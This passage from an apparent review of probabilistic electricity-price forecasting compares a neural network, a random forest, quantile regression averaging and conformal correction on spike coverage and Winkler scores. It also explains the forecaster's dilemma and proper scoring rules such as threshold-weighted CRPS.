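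Switching from the network to the forest would have lowered the Winkler score from 51.2 to 47.8, nearly half of the improvement that QRA achieved. Combining the models accounted for the rest. The forest covered slightly more of the hours with prices above 200 pounds than QRA did, but QRA's intervals were 10% narrower on average.

A fairer test of recalibration would apply conformal prediction to the forest or to the combination. Another would run QRA on the network's quantiles alone, to separate the effect of the regression from that of the extra model. It would also help to test a plain average of the network and the forest, since their weights were often roughly equal.

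The correction was also the same for every hour of the day. A normalised version could have widened the intervals more when forecast residual load was high, and a grouped version could have calibrated those hours separately. The failure to cover price spikes is therefore evidence against uniform corrections rather than conformal prediction in general.

The correction also had little to fix at the 90% level, where the network already covered 89.5% of prices. The 80% intervals were a better test because they covered only 77.8%. The rolling correction raised this to 80.1%, but the Winkler score still worsened slightly, from 39.5 to 39.8. As shown earlier, small corrections to coverage usually have little effect on such scores.

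A forecaster can also do both, which worked best for Dutot and colleagues on French prices, although they did not study price peaks separately.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The coverage figures for high prices are based on 52 hours. The network covered 6 of them, the corrected network 10, QRA 34 and the forest 37. If the hours were independent, 95% confidence intervals would be about 5% to 23% for the network and 52% to 77% for QRA. But price spikes tend to come in groups, and one week in January contained 13 of the year's 123 hours above 150 pounds. If the 52 hours provided only as much information as 13 independent ones, the uncertainty would roughly double, and the two ranges would only just avoid overlapping. The differences between QRA and the forest, and between the network with and without correction, are too small to mean much.

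Selecting hours by their outcomes causes a different problem, which more data would not solve. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecast look better than an ideal one. In the paper's simulation, a predictable part accounted for one-third of the variance in outcomes and random noise for two-thirds. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, while the unconditional one always issued the long-run distribution. An "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to the perfect forecast.

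| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Coverage has the same problem. In this simulation, the perfect forecast's 90% intervals would cover only about 48% of the highest 5% of outcomes. The extremist forecast's intervals would cover about 65% of those high outcomes but only 8% of all outcomes.

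Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite this work and fixed their thresholds before looking at the test data, so they couldn't choose thresholds to favour one model. The dilemma remains, because the selection still depends on the outcome.

It is also unclear what coverage an ideal forecast would have had in the 52 hours, the highest 0.6% of the year. In Lerch and colleagues' example, an ideal forecast would cover about 14% of outcomes that extreme. If the predictable part accounted for 90% of the variance instead of a third, the forecast would cover about 78% of them. Electricity prices don't follow either model, but the network's 12% coverage can't simply be compared with 90% coverage.

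The pinball loss at the 95% quantile is better evidence, because it includes every hour and penalises a forecast that predicts spikes too often. Over the whole year, the network had the highest loss at 1.39, compared with 1.22 for the forest and 1.15 for QRA. QRA's loss was 17% lower than the network's. Agrawal and O'Sullivan did not test whether differences at individual quantiles were statistically significant.

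Forecasters who want to focus on spikes can instead select hours by what they knew beforehand. Coverage in hours with forecast residual load above 30 gigawatts, for example, would be a fair test, and an ideal forecast would reach 90%. Another option is the threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column of the table:

∫ w(x)·(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

If w(x) were 1 above 200 pounds and 0 below, this score would measure only how well a forecast predicts prices above 200. It would still count every hour, including those when a predicted spike did not happen. The score is proper, and the perfect forecast again ranked first in the simulation. But the score can't make up for a shortage of extreme hours. In Lerch and colleagues' first simulations of the Diebold-Mariano test, weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at detecting which forecast was correct.
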